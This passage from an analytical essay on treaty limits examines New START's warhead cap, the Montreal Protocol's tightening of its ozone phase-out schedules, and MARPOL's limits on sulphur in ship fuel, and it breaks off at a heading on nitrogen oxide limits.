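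A sceptic could say that the 1,550-warhead limit held because neither country wanted more, which would make the treaty shallow in the sense that Downs and colleagues meant. Russia's figures support this. Russia met the warhead and vehicle limits on the first day, and in 2022 it still had 160 fewer deployed vehicles than the treaty allowed, so the limit of 700 was probably never a constraint for it. The American negotiators also believed that the United States could meet its security aims under the limits, since each side already had enough weapons to threaten the other.

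The warhead limit, by contrast, seems to have constrained Russia. Its total was one below the limit in 2022, when its missiles had room for hundreds more warheads, which is hard to explain unless the limit was holding the number down. The US Navy closed missile tubes and the US military removed 182 delivery vehicles from its deployed force, and it probably would not have done all of that without a treaty. In return for approving the treaty, several senators demanded a plan for modernizing the arsenal, and the Obama administration raised its proposed spending on warhead programmes to about $85 billion over ten years.

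Existing plans also matched the limit partly because the limit had shaped them. Both countries designed their modernization programmes on the assumption that neither would exceed New START levels, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The US Air Force, for example, planned to put a single warhead on each of its next land-based missiles. Such weapons stay in service for decades, so a limit can keep affecting arsenals after it expires. The quiet months since February are therefore not proof that the limit never mattered.

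New START therefore passes the counterfactual test, but modestly. It reduced the American force, probably kept Russian warheads in storage, and made each side's future forces easier for the other to predict. It did little to reduce the number of Russian missiles and bombers.

### Did politics end a sound limit?

Defenders of numeric limits can point out that the limit of 1,550 warheads did not cause the crisis of 2023. Russia stopped the inspections during its war in Ukraine and demanded an end to American support for Kyiv, a demand that no other warhead total would have met. Two and a half years later, Russia offered to keep the same limits. Both facts suggest that Moscow did not consider 1,550 too low.

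The treaty also lasted for all fifteen years that its text allowed, so it passes the lifespan test. But the two governments failed to replace it. In 2013, Putin rebuffed an American proposal for talks on cutting the arsenals by another third, and talks in 2020 ended without agreement. The treaty allowed only one extension, and once that was used, either government could let the cap expire by not agreeing to a new one.

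Politics had already damaged the treaty before it expired. It was meant to make each side's forces predictable to the other as well as to limit them, and it largely stopped providing that predictability when inspections and data exchanges ended. By then, some critics were calling it a "zombie" treaty. They have a point, but it can be overstated, because US intelligence agencies were still confident that Russia had not built up on a large scale. That was useful to know even though a few extra warheads could not be ruled out.

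The breakdown was arguably not purely political. Russia worried about American missile defences, which New START acknowledged in its preamble but did not limit. The number of warheads a country needs depends on how many it expects to get through. If Russia expects a defence to stop 200 of its warheads, 1,550 warheads give it the same deterrent that 1,350 would without that defence. Russia's offer to keep to the limits for another year suggests that it still found 1,550 acceptable, but missile defences could make the same number harder to agree on next time.

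### The missing party

The American government says a limit on two countries no longer makes sense now that China is building up its arsenal. This is a missing-party problem, in which a treaty binds only its members but the right limit also depends on a state outside it. If three states limited their herring catch to 40,000 tonnes and a fourth began landing another 15,000, the stock could collapse even if the three obeyed their treaty. The effect is less direct with nuclear weapons, because an outsider's warheads change how many the members think they need.

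China is building up its nuclear arsenal quickly. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has about 600 warheads, with more in production. The Pentagon gives a similar figure, nearly three times its estimate for 2020, and expects China to have 1,000 warheads by 2030. Obama and Medvedev could largely ignore China when they signed New START.

Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told CFR that the treaty's limits were built for another time and that the United States needs a modest increase to cover a growing number of targets in China. To use invented figures, if China added 300 missile silos and American planners wanted to aim two warheads at each, they would need 600 more warheads, but the country in the worked example has room for only 110. NIPP argues that extending New START would have raised the risk of a Chinese war against Taiwan by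 weakening American deterrence.

This argument depends on what the warheads are for. A country that wants to be able to destroy an opponent's missiles in their silos needs more warheads whenever the opponent builds more silos. If it only wants to be sure of striking back, it needs enough warheads left after an attack to do so, and a few hundred more Chinese warheads change that number much less. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department official, told CFR that there is another difficulty. If the United States increases its number, Russia and China can increase theirs, which would leave the United States in the same relative position as before.

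Giving up the limit also lets Russia add warheads, a drawback that the American case tends to leave out. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add 600 to 700 warheads to its existing missiles. China will add about 400 by 2030 if the Pentagon's forecast is right. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, warned the Senate in February about having to deal with the Chinese build-up and a rapid Russian one at the same time. So even someone who worries mainly about China has a reason to keep the limit on Russia. Putin's offer was for a single year. A large American build-up would have taken longer than that, so accepting the offer would probably have delayed very little.

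The growth of China's arsenal is thus a good reason to want a different agreement, but a weaker reason to refuse to keep the old limits in the meantime. The 1,550-warhead limit was still restraining the two largest arsenals when it lapsed, so China's growth does not show that it had misfired. It might have misfired in the 2030s if China approached American numbers. The treaty could have dealt with that only through an amendment, which would have needed the same approval in both countries as the treaty itself.

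Adding China would also require a limit that China, the United States and Russia could all accept. A common limit of 1,550 would allow China to more than double its present stockpile. A common limit of 600 would require the United States and Russia to remove more than 60% of the warheads New START let them deploy. Limits in proportion to present arsenals would commit China to inferiority by treaty, much as the Washington Naval Treaty committed Japan. China says the United States and Russia should first reduce their much larger arsenals.

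The counting rule would be a problem too. China has traditionally kept most of its warheads in storage, away from its missiles, so New START's method would have counted few of them. If a new treaty counted stored warheads, inspectors would need access to storage sites, which none of these treaties gave American or Russian inspectors the right to check. Russia has asked for France and Britain to take part as well, and each new party would bring another dispute over its share.

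## Ozone phase-out schedules and how they were tightened

The Montreal Protocol's central limit lasted less than three years, while New START's limit of 1,550 warheads stayed the same for fifteen. In September 1987, negotiators agreed that from 1998 rich countries would consume half as many chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In June 1990, before the first cut was due, governments replaced the halving with a complete phase-out.

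Defenders of numeric limits tend to cite the Montreal Protocol first. It shows in unusual detail how governments can correct a number that was wrong at the start. Because it is a case picked for its success, it can't show how often limits succeed.

### How the treaty counts

CFCs are so stable that almost nothing breaks them down near the ground. Over several years they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A free chlorine atom then takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and passes it on to a stray oxygen atom:

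Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the reaction unchanged, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a less reactive compound. Bromine, which comes partly from fire-fighting gases called halons, also destroys ozone and is roughly sixty times as destructive per atom. Losses are worst over Antarctica in spring. NOAA (2026), the American ocean and weather agency, explains that a ring of wind traps air there that is cold enough to form clouds, and chlorine and bromine react with the cloud particles, which speeds up the destruction.

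Because the gases differ so much, the treaty weights each one by its *ozone-depleting potential*. This is the ozone that a kilogram of the gas destroys, divided by the ozone that a kilogram of CFC-11 destroys. CFC-11, once the standard gas for blowing foam, therefore has a weight of 1.0. The most damaging halon has a weight of 10, and HCFC-22, a refrigerant that mostly breaks down before it reaches the stratosphere, has a weight of only 0.055. A country that uses 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 100 tonnes of HCFC-22 has used

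(100 × 1.0) + (100 × 0.055) = 105.5 weighted tonnes.

If a country replaced all its CFC-11 with HCFC-22 and still used 200 tonnes of gas, its total weighted by ozone-depleting potential would drop to 11 tonnes. This made HCFCs an attractive stopgap. The treaty sets separate caps for CFCs, halons and HCFCs, so a country cannot offset extra halon use by using fewer CFCs.

Within each group, the method resembles the blue whale unit, but it weights chemicals by the harm they do, whereas the blue whale unit weighted species by how much oil they yielded. A given amount of ozone damage has about the same effect whether it comes from CFC-11 or CFC-12, but a surviving population of sei whales does not make up for the loss of blue whales.

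Consumption also has a special meaning in the treaty:

consumption = production + imports − exports.

The treaty counts a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 300 weighted tonnes, imports 40 and exports 240 has therefore consumed 100, even if all 100 are still in a warehouse. Governments could count what left a small number of factories and what crossed a border, but they could not measure leaks from millions of refrigerators. Consumption is thus a proxy for emissions, which can lag it by decades because gas escapes slowly from products such as foam panels. The treaty also caps production, which it defines to exclude *feedstock*, meaning gas that a factory uses up entirely in making other chemicals.

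### Three schedules in five years

The 1987 text froze rich countries' CFC consumption at the 1986 level from July 1989, then required cuts of 20% from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. The next version, agreed in London and reprinted in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required a 50% cut from 1995, an 85% cut from 1997 and a full phase-out from 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, governments brought the full phase-out forward to 1996, with a 75% cut in 1994.

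The three schedules allowed a rich country that consumed 100 units in 1986 to consume the following amounts. The figures 90 and 65 are averages for years when the limit changed in July.

| Year | 1987 text | London (1990) | Copenhagen (1992) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1992, each year | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1993 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
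| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1998 | 65 | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| From 2000, each year | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, 1990–2010 | 1,375 | 645 | 450 |

The London schedule was looser than the original in 1993 and 1994 because it dropped the 20% cut. Over two decades, however, it allowed less than half as much as the original, and the Copenhagen schedule allowed about a third as much as the original.

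The halving of CFCs agreed in 1987 would not have protected the ozone layer even with perfect compliance. CFCs stay in the air so long that the amount there depends on many years of emissions. Suppose the world releases 100 units a year and sunlight destroys 15. The amount in the air grows by 85 units a year, and halving emissions only slows the growth to 35. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that emissions would have to fall by about 85% just to stop concentrations from rising. The inadequate first limit did no lasting harm because governments replaced it in time.

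The negotiators had less evidence than their successors. British scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, but when the negotiators signed, nobody had yet established that CFCs caused it. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) goes a little too far in calling ozone depletion "still only theoretical" at that point. Within weeks of the signing, measurements from aircraft confirmed that CFCs were the cause. In March 1988, a panel of scientists reported that ozone was also thinning over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere. Days later the American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced that it would stop making them.

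The London text also committed governments to a review in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule", and the Copenhagen schedule came out of that review.

The zero limits had exceptions. Under the London text, producers could keep making up to 15% of their 1986 output to meet the basic needs of developing countries. Governments could also exempt uses they agreed were essential, such as asthma inhalers. DeSombre notes that governments set up a process for judging these requests and rejected a number of them. Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person had ten extra years for each step, and their CFC phase-out was due in 2010.

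### How an adjustment works

Governments made both CFC changes through a procedure called *adjustment*. Panels of scientists and engineers report at least every four years on the state of the ozone layer, which substitutes exist and what they cost. Any party can then propose a new schedule, and the secretariat must circulate the proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. At the meeting, the parties must make every effort to reach consensus, but they can vote if they fail.

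The original rule for adjusting the schedules required the approval of two thirds of the parties, together accounting for at least half of the members' total consumption. A few large consumers could therefore join to block a change. The London meeting replaced the consumption condition with a double majority. An adjustment now needs two thirds of the parties voting, including more than half of the developing countries voting and more than half of the others. If 110 developing and 40 developed countries vote, it needs 100 votes, with at least 56 from developing countries and 21 from developed ones. A hundred developing countries could not impose a schedule without support from developed countries, and all 40 developed countries would still need the votes of at least 60 developing ones.

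An adopted adjustment to the Montreal Protocol binds every party six months after formal notification, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. A party that cannot accept an adjustment has to leave the treaty. DeSombre points out that this procedure avoids the two usual ways of making international environmental law, which are to require ratification or, as in whaling, to let a commission make rules that states can opt out of. Shipping treaties use another shortcut, tacit acceptance, in which a change takes effect unless enough states object.

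Adjustments can change the schedule or the ozone weight of any gas already on the treaty's lists. Adding a gas takes an *amendment*, which binds only the states that ratify it. The London meeting produced one of each on 29 June 1990. The adjustment took effect for every party on 7 March 1991. The amendment, which added more chemicals and created a fund for developing countries, took effect in August 1992. By DeSombre's count, 34 of the treaty's 170 parties had not ratified the London amendment by September 1999, and 71 had not ratified the Copenhagen amendment.

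The parties agreed the most recent amendment in Kigali in October 2016. It covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that replaced CFCs and HCFCs. HFCs do not deplete ozone, but they strongly warm the climate. The amendment needed 20 ratifications and took effect in January 2019. According to *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, 175 of the 198 parties had ratified it ten years after its adoption. That is a good result for an amendment, but 23 parties remain outside it. An adjustment would have covered all 198 within about a year.

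Governments have made adjustments less often than their reputation suggests. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists seven meetings, five of them in the 1990s. In 2007, governments brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs. The next adjustment, in 2018, slightly loosened the rules by letting rich countries use their small remaining HCFC allowance for purposes such as servicing fire-suppression equipment. A procedure for quick revision can loosen a limit as easily as tighten it. Governments tightened the ozone limits mostly in the early years, when evidence of ozone damage was mounting and substitutes were getting cheaper.

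Governments have adopted every adjustment by consensus, so they have never used the voting rules to pass one. The possibility of a vote may have encouraged compromise, though that is hard to prove.

### What happened to consumption and to the ozone layer

World consumption of the controlled gases fell from about 1.8 million weighted tonnes in 1987 to under 50,000 around 2010. At the parties' meeting in November 2026, the head of the Ozone Secretariat put the phase-out at 99.5%. Governments report most of the data behind these figures, but unlike counts of warheads or whales, they can be checked by anyone with a suitable instrument for measuring the gases in the atmosphere.

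The atmosphere has recovered much more slowly than production has fallen. By 2020, the chlorine entering the stratosphere from these gases was only 11.5% below its 1993 peak, and bromine was 14.5% below its 1999 peak, according to ECO Magazine's *Montreal Protocol Emerges as a Powerful Climate Treaty*. CFC-11 stays in the air for about 50 years on average and CFC-12 for about 100, and old equipment is still leaking both. Progress looks better when measured against the level before the ozone hole appeared, which is the level that matters for recovery. Excess chlorine and bromine above that level over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO)'s *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. In the 2022 edition of their four-yearly scientific assessment, WMO and the UN Environment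 Programme expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, provided that policies stayed in place. The next full edition is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of the treaty's success or failure because it also depends on the weather. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a maximum ozone deficit more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average. In 2026, NOAA and NASA measured the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of records, averaging 25 million square kilometres. They attribute its size to an unusually strong ring of polar wind. NASA's Paul Newman estimated that the same weather would have produced a hole one to two million square miles larger with the chemical levels of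 2000.

Scientists have estimated the treaty's effect by modelling the atmosphere without it. In a 2009 simulation by Newman and colleagues, emissions kept growing by 3% a year. By 2020, 17% of the world's ozone was gone, and by 2065, 67%, and the sunburning radiation in northern summers more than doubled. A British-led team found in 2015 that the Antarctic hole would already have been about 40% larger by 2013. The US Environmental Protection Agency has estimated that the treaty will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer in the United States among people born between 1890 and 2100.

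These models compare the treaty with a world in which nobody restrained CFCs for decades. That differs slightly from the counterfactual test, because some governments would surely have acted on their own. The United States, for example, had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that by the end of the 1980s many countries had cut their CFC emissions further than the treaty yet required, so the treaty may have recorded cuts they wanted to make anyway. This is another example of screening, and a reasonable objection to giving the halving agreed in 1987 much credit.

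This objection applies less to the later schedules. The early cuts came largely from spray cans, where cheap alternatives already existed, while refrigeration, foam and electronics needed new chemicals or new equipment. Companies would also have been slower to invest in these if they could have moved production to countries without rules. Some of the early cuts may themselves have been a response to the negotiations, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. The models' figure of 67% is best read as an upper limit on what the treaty prevented, but even a small fraction of that would be a larger effect than any of the other limits examined so far can be credited with.

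### The CFC-11 emissions that should have stopped

In 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012. Every country was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11 by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006.

They found the increase by a kind of bookkeeping. Stations far from any factory measure how much CFC-11 is in the air, and chemists know roughly how fast sunlight destroys it. The rest follows:

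emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed.

In approximate figures, the atmosphere held 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11 and lost a fiftieth of that, or 110,000 tonnes, each year. If the total fell by only 45,000 tonnes a year, emissions must have replaced the other 65,000. Old foam and refrigerators could account for perhaps 50,000 tonnes of these emissions. The remaining 15,000 suggested unreported new production.

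The method could show that somebody was releasing the gas but not who. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11 to make foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019, a team using stations in South Korea and Japan traced at least 40 to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The source of the rest remains uncertain. China inspected foam makers and closed illegal plants. Global emissions fell to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, close to their level before the increase, and emissions from eastern China also fell. Given the timing, exposure and enforcement probably caused the decline.

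This episode should not count as a misfire, because the limit of zero was right. Compliance failed for about six years, and the cheating came to light only because scientists were measuring the gas themselves. Unlike New START's inspections, those measurements did not depend on the consent of the country being checked.

The atmospheric check has gaps, however. The Asian stations happened to be downwind of the factories, and large parts of the world have no station nearby. In November 2026, governments discussed adding stations in the Global South but adopted no decision because they could not agree on matters such as the arrangements for host countries.

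A similar discrepancy remains unexplained. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas that factories create as a by-product when they make HCFC-22, and the Kigali Amendment controls it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025) reports that emissions inferred from atmospheric measurements exceeded reported and estimated emissions by 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes. The treaty's technical panel had found no new industry or source that could account for the gap, so independent measurement can evidently reveal a discrepancy long before anyone identifies who is responsible. The 2026 meeting asked for further analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily.

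### Feedstock outside the count

The feedstock exclusion is closer to a fault in the treaty itself. Governments left feedstock out because they expected factories to turn almost all of it into other chemicals, so counting it would burden chemical companies for no benefit. But some does escape into the air, and the quantities used as feedstock have grown. A million tonnes of feedstock a year would produce 5,000 tonnes of emissions at a leakage rate of 0.5% and 30,000 tonnes at 3%. These emissions would be legal and would not count as consumption.

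The 2022 assessment found that several gases, including some CFCs still used as feedstock, were escaping in larger amounts than expected, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). Other researchers reported in 2023 that emissions of five minor CFCs had risen between 2010 and 2020, though their effect on ozone was still small. Three of the five can come from producing HFCs, the gases that replaced CFCs. However, feedstock emissions and space debris together could delay ozone recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s, according to new research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The delay from feedstock alone should be shorter, since that estimate is the top of a range and includes both causes.

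By the definition used for the other cases, this is a partial misfire, because the emissions would continue even if every party obeyed the text. The quick procedure can't easily fix it. The exclusion is part of the treaty's definition of production, so removing it would take an amendment and years of ratifications. Governments could meanwhile agree on guidance for reducing leaks, but in November 2025 they postponed a decision on feedstocks.

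### How far the success carries over

DeSombre called the ozone treaty "a remarkable treaty process, but a particular one as well". She considered it particular mainly because of the industry involved. Some of the largest producers of the gases were also the companies best placed to sell the substitutes, so a ban would create a new market for them even as it destroyed an old one. American firms faced stricter laws at home in any case and preferred rules that would bind their foreign competitors too. The gases were specific, man-made and used for a limited range of purposes. Scientists could also settle the main uncertainties more easily than in comparable problems.

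Two other features of the treaty gave countries reasons to join. From 1990, members banned imports of CFCs from countries that had not joined, and from 1993 they stopped exporting CFCs to those countries. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that these trade restrictions were decisive, because each new member made staying out less attractive. The treaty's Multilateral Fund also pays developing countries' extra costs of switching away from controlled chemicals. Governments agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier years.

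The other view is that the treaty succeeded in large part because of its design, and that the same design would work elsewhere. The best argument for this view is that the treaty helped create some of the lucky circumstances. By DeSombre's own account, no substitute was readily apparent when negotiations began, and any substitute seemed likely to be expensive. Companies then found alternatives at far less cost than many had predicted, partly because a fixed schedule guaranteed them a market. The engineers on the technical panels came largely from the industries that used the gases, and what they learned about alternatives informed the next adjustment. On this view, a schedule that starts modestly and tightens as substitutes appear could work for other products that nobody yet knows how to replace.

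Events since 2000 partly support each side. DeSombre worried that large developing countries might refuse to phase out the gases when their turn came, but China closed its last legal CFC plants in 2007, ahead of schedule, and developing countries as a group largely met the 2010 deadline. This record counts in favour of the grace period and the fund. Her concern about the black market was better founded, as the Chinese foam makers showed.

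The Kigali Amendment seems to have successfully applied the ozone treaty's design to a climate problem. The Ozone Secretariat reports that almost all parties have met their first HFC targets and that world production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Before the amendment, consumption had been growing by 10 to 15% a year. But HFCs were an easy second case because they come from the same industry as the ozone-depleting chemicals and go into the same kinds of equipment, and the same fund pays for the change. The secretariat argues that the treaty's model suited HFCs because substitutes already existed for many of their uses.

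Kyoto's drafters borrowed much of their design from the ozone treaties, including a general convention followed by a protocol with numeric limits, cuts from a base year, and lighter duties for developing countries. But carbon dioxide was harder to limit, because it comes from nearly every part of an economy and no small group of companies stood to profit from replacing it. Kyoto also lacked the ozone treaties' adjustment procedure and trade restrictions, so we can't tell from its disappointing record whether the missing provisions or the harder problem explains the result.

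The whaling commission is a better test of quick revision by itself, because it voted on its quota every year and still did not lower it in time. Its members could opt out, which parties to the ozone treaty cannot, but it probably mattered more that the whaling companies had no substitute to sell, so each cut was simply a loss to them. That comparison supports DeSombre. Adjustment seems to have let parties tighten the ozone limits much faster once the main producers could accept a phase-out, and the slow ratification of the London amendment gives an idea of the delay it avoided. It probably could not have persuaded those producers without the threat of national laws and the prospect of selling substitutes.

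A treaty on another subject could still copy the regular assessments, the planned reviews and the weights based on harm with little downside. The rule that binds dissenting members is riskier to copy. Because governments have adopted every adjustment by consensus, no large producer has yet had to choose between obeying a schedule it voted against and leaving the treaty.

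## Sulphur and nitrogen oxide limits for ships under MARPOL

Under the shipping treaties' tacit acceptance procedure, an amendment takes effect unless enough states object. The procedure is similar to adjustment under the ozone treaty, except that it does not bind a government that rejects the change in time. Governments used it to lower the global limit on sulphur in ship fuel from 4.5% to 0.50%, and to cut the nitrogen oxides that new ships' engines may emit in some seas by about 80%. They revised both sets of limits on the same day in 2008, but the sulphur limit has worked well and the nitrogen oxide limits much less well.

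### How tacit acceptance works

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, turned to tacit acceptance because the older method had stopped working. Under the 1960 treaty on safety at sea, an amendment took effect only after two thirds of the member states had formally accepted it. Governments adopted amendments to that treaty six times between 1966 and 1973, but none ever received enough acceptances to take effect, according to IMO's *Conventions*. Most governments probably had no objection and just never replied.

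MARPOL, the 1973 convention on pollution from ships, treats governments as accepting a change to its technical annexes unless they object. South Africa's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act, 1986* reprints the article that sets out this procedure. IMO's *Resolution MEPC.328(76)* (2021) revised Annex VI, which covers air pollution, to add limits on ships' carbon intensity. It also gives dates for the steps in the procedure.

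| Step | Rule | 2021 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Circulation | At least six months before the committee considers the proposal | After the committee's meeting in November 2020 |
| Adoption | Two thirds of the parties present and voting | 17 June 2021 |
| Objection period | At least ten months | Until 1 May 2022 |
| Entry into force | Six months after acceptance | 1 November 2022 |

These amendments would have failed if one third of the parties had objected, or if the objecting parties' merchant fleets had made up half of the world's gross tonnage, a measure of ships' volume. Annex VI had 100 parties in June 2021, according to DieselNet's *IMO Marine Engine Regulations*, so one third meant 34 objections. Far fewer parties could reach half of the tonnage, because shipowners register their ships in a handful of countries. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together have about 45%, so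 those three and one other large registry could block any amendment.

When the committee adopts an amendment, it can instead choose *explicit acceptance*. The amendment then takes effect only after two thirds of the parties, with at least half of world tonnage, have accepted it, and it binds only the parties that accepted. Suppose 40 of 100 parties accept an amendment in writing, 10 with small fleets object and 50 never reply. The amendment takes effect under tacit acceptance, because 10 objections are fewer than the 34 needed to block it, but it fails under explicit acceptance, which requires 67 acceptances.

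The history of Annex VI gives a rough idea of the time saved. Governments adopted the annex in September 1997 as a separate protocol, which needed ratification by 15 states with half of world tonnage. Samoa became the fifteenth in May 2004, and the annex took effect a year later, almost eight years after its adoption. The committee adopted a much stricter revision on 10 October 2008, and it took effect less than 21 months later, on 1 July 2010 (IMO's *Resolution MEPC.176(58)* (2008)).

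A party can opt out of an amendment by formally rejecting it before it takes effect. This has limited benefit for shipowners, because MARPOL requires parties to treat visiting ships from non-member states no more favourably than ships from member states. A ship whose government had rejected the sulphur limit would still have to meet it in Rotterdam or Singapore.

### Sulphur limits from 4.5% to 0.50%

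Most large ships used to burn heavy fuel oil, the sulphur-rich residue left after a refinery has extracted petrol and diesel. Nearly all the sulphur leaves the funnel as sulphur dioxide, which irritates the lungs, forms fine particles and contributes to acid rain. Sulphur makes up half the mass of sulphur dioxide, so 100 tonnes of fuel with 3.5% sulphur produce about 7 tonnes of the gas. The sulphur content of fuel is therefore a close measure of sulphur dioxide emissions per tonne burned, but limiting it does not limit how much fuel ships burn.

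Annex VI sets a global limit and a stricter one for *emission control areas*, which are mostly busy coastal seas. The Baltic and the North Sea were the first. Later ones include the waters off most of the United States and Canada and, since May 2025, the Mediterranean.

| From | Global limit | Limit in control areas | Sulphur dioxide per 100 tonnes of fuel (global / control areas) |
|---|---|---|---|
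| May 2005 | 4.5% | 1.5% | 9 / 3 tonnes |
| July 2010 | 4.5% | 1.0% | 9 / 2 tonnes |
| January 2012 | 3.5% | 1.0% | 7 / 2 tonnes |
| January 2015 | 3.5% | 0.10% | 7 / 0.2 tonnes |
| January 2020 | 0.50% | 0.10% | 1 / 0.2 tonnes |

The first global cap, 4.5% sulphur, constrained almost no one. The 1997 text required IMO to monitor the sulphur content of ship fuel worldwide, and the average for heavy fuel oil stayed between about 2.4% and 2.7%. Hardly any fuel exceeded the cap. Compliance was therefore almost perfect but changed little, as Downs and colleagues would expect of a shallow agreement. Even the 3.5% cap of 2012 was well above the average. Only the limits in control areas forced many ships to buy different fuel.

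The 2008 revision made a much deeper cut, to 0.50% in 2020, more than eleven years ahead. The committee adopted it unanimously, according to DieselNet's *IMO adopts Tier II/III emission standards and fuel requirements for ships* (2008). Governments did not know whether refineries could make enough low-sulphur fuel by then, so they required a review of the fuel supply by 2018. If the review found too little, they could postpone the limit until 2025, but the review could not change the 0.50% figure. The 2020 date would stand unless governments decided that ships could not meet it.

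The Dutch consultancy CE Delft did the review for IMO and concluded in 2016 that there would be enough fuel. A rival study for shipowners' and oil-industry groups predicted that refineries would not produce enough. A third study estimated that waiting until 2025 would cause about 570,000 additional premature deaths. On 28 October 2016, the committee confirmed the 2020 date in IMO's *Resolution MEPC.280(70)* (2016), which gave refineries a little over three years to prepare.

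Governments later closed a gap in enforcement. An inspector who found high-sulphur fuel in a ship's tanks would have had to prove that the crew had burned it at sea. From March 2020, ships without a *scrubber* could no longer carry such fuel for their own engines, according to IMO's *Implementation of sulphur 2020 limit*. A scrubber washes sulphur dioxide out of the exhaust with water, and governments accept it as an alternative to cleaner fuel. Most scrubbers discharge the used water into the sea, along with some of the pollution.

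### What the 2020 limit changed

Ships switched fuel almost at once. During 2020, IMO received only 55 reports of ships that could not find compliant fuel, in a world fleet of about 60,000, so the feared shortages did not happen. IMO estimates that sulphur oxide emissions from shipping fell by about 70%.

That estimate relies mainly on what suppliers and shipowners report, but outsiders can check individual ships without boarding them. A sensor on a bridge, drone or aircraft measures how far sulphur dioxide and carbon dioxide in a ship's exhaust plume rise above their levels in the surrounding air. Because ship fuel is about 87% carbon, the ratio of the two gases gives its sulphur content:

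sulphur content (%) ≈ 0.232 × sulphur dioxide (parts per billion) / carbon dioxide (parts per million).

A ship's plume with 86 parts per billion of extra sulphur dioxide and 40 parts per million of extra carbon dioxide comes from fuel with about 0.50% sulphur. Plume surveys in the North Sea and the Baltic have generally found that well over 90% of ships meet the stricter 0.10% limit there.

Hardly anyone takes such measurements in mid-ocean, where cheating would be easiest. Satellites provide indirect evidence, because sulphur particles from ships' funnels create bright lines in low clouds, known as ship tracks. Tianle Yuan of NASA and colleagues found that these tracks fell by about half in 2020, to the lowest level in their records. The pandemic reduced shipping that year, but not nearly enough to explain the drop.

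The limit easily passes the counterfactual test. In January 2020, compliant fuel cost roughly $300 a tonne more than high-sulphur fuel, and shipowners in a competitive market would not have paid the difference voluntarily. Some governments might have imposed limits in their own waters, as China had begun to do, but they could not have covered the open ocean. The limit also served its main purpose. Mikhail Sofiev and colleagues (2018) used a model to estimate that it would prevent about 137,000 premature deaths a year, and that around 250,000 a year would still occur with the cleaner fuel.

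### Warming from cleaner exhaust

The sulphur limit also warmed the planet slightly, because more sunlight reached the sea when ships emitted less sulphur. Sulphate particles reflect sunlight, and they brighten clouds because water condenses on them into more, smaller droplets.

Researchers agree on the direction of this effect but not on its size. They express the size as a *radiative forcing*, the change in the energy that the Earth absorbs, in watts per square metre. The total forcing from all human influences since 1750 is about 3 watts per square metre.

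Ragnhild Skeie and colleagues (2024) compared several climate models and found a forcing of 0.06 to 0.09 watts per square metre. Masaru Yoshioka and colleagues (2024) estimated 0.13, enough to warm the world by about 0.04°C over the following decades. Yuan and colleagues (2024) estimated 0.2 over the oceans alone, or about 0.14 for the whole planet, but they expected faster warming of around 0.16°C within seven years.

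James Hansen and colleagues (2025) estimate a forcing of about 0.5, far outside this range. They inferred much of it from satellite measurements, which show that the Earth has been absorbing more sunlight, especially over busy shipping regions. But clouds also change because of natural variation and warming itself, so cleaner fuel may not explain all of the extra absorption. On the other hand, models may underestimate how strongly particles affect clouds, which is one of the most uncertain parts of climate science. The lower estimates seem more likely, but even if they are right, cleaner fuel may have contributed noticeably to the record temperatures of 2023 and 2024.

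Whether the warming makes the limit a misfire depends on how broadly one defines its purpose. Annex VI is about air pollution, and by that standard the limit worked. Scientists had warned of the warming before 2020. Sofiev and colleagues estimated that the cleaner fuel would raise total human-caused climate forcing by about 3%.

A differently designed limit might have kept more of the cooling. Antti-Ilari Partanen and colleagues (2013) modelled clean fuel near coasts and high-sulphur fuel on the open ocean, where fewer people breathe the exhaust. But governments would have had to permit pollution in order to cool the climate, and the benefit would have depended on ships continuing to pollute. The 2020 limit exposed warming that greenhouse gases had already caused, so the case against it is weaker than it might seem from the temperature estimates alone.

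### Nitrogen oxide limits by engine speed

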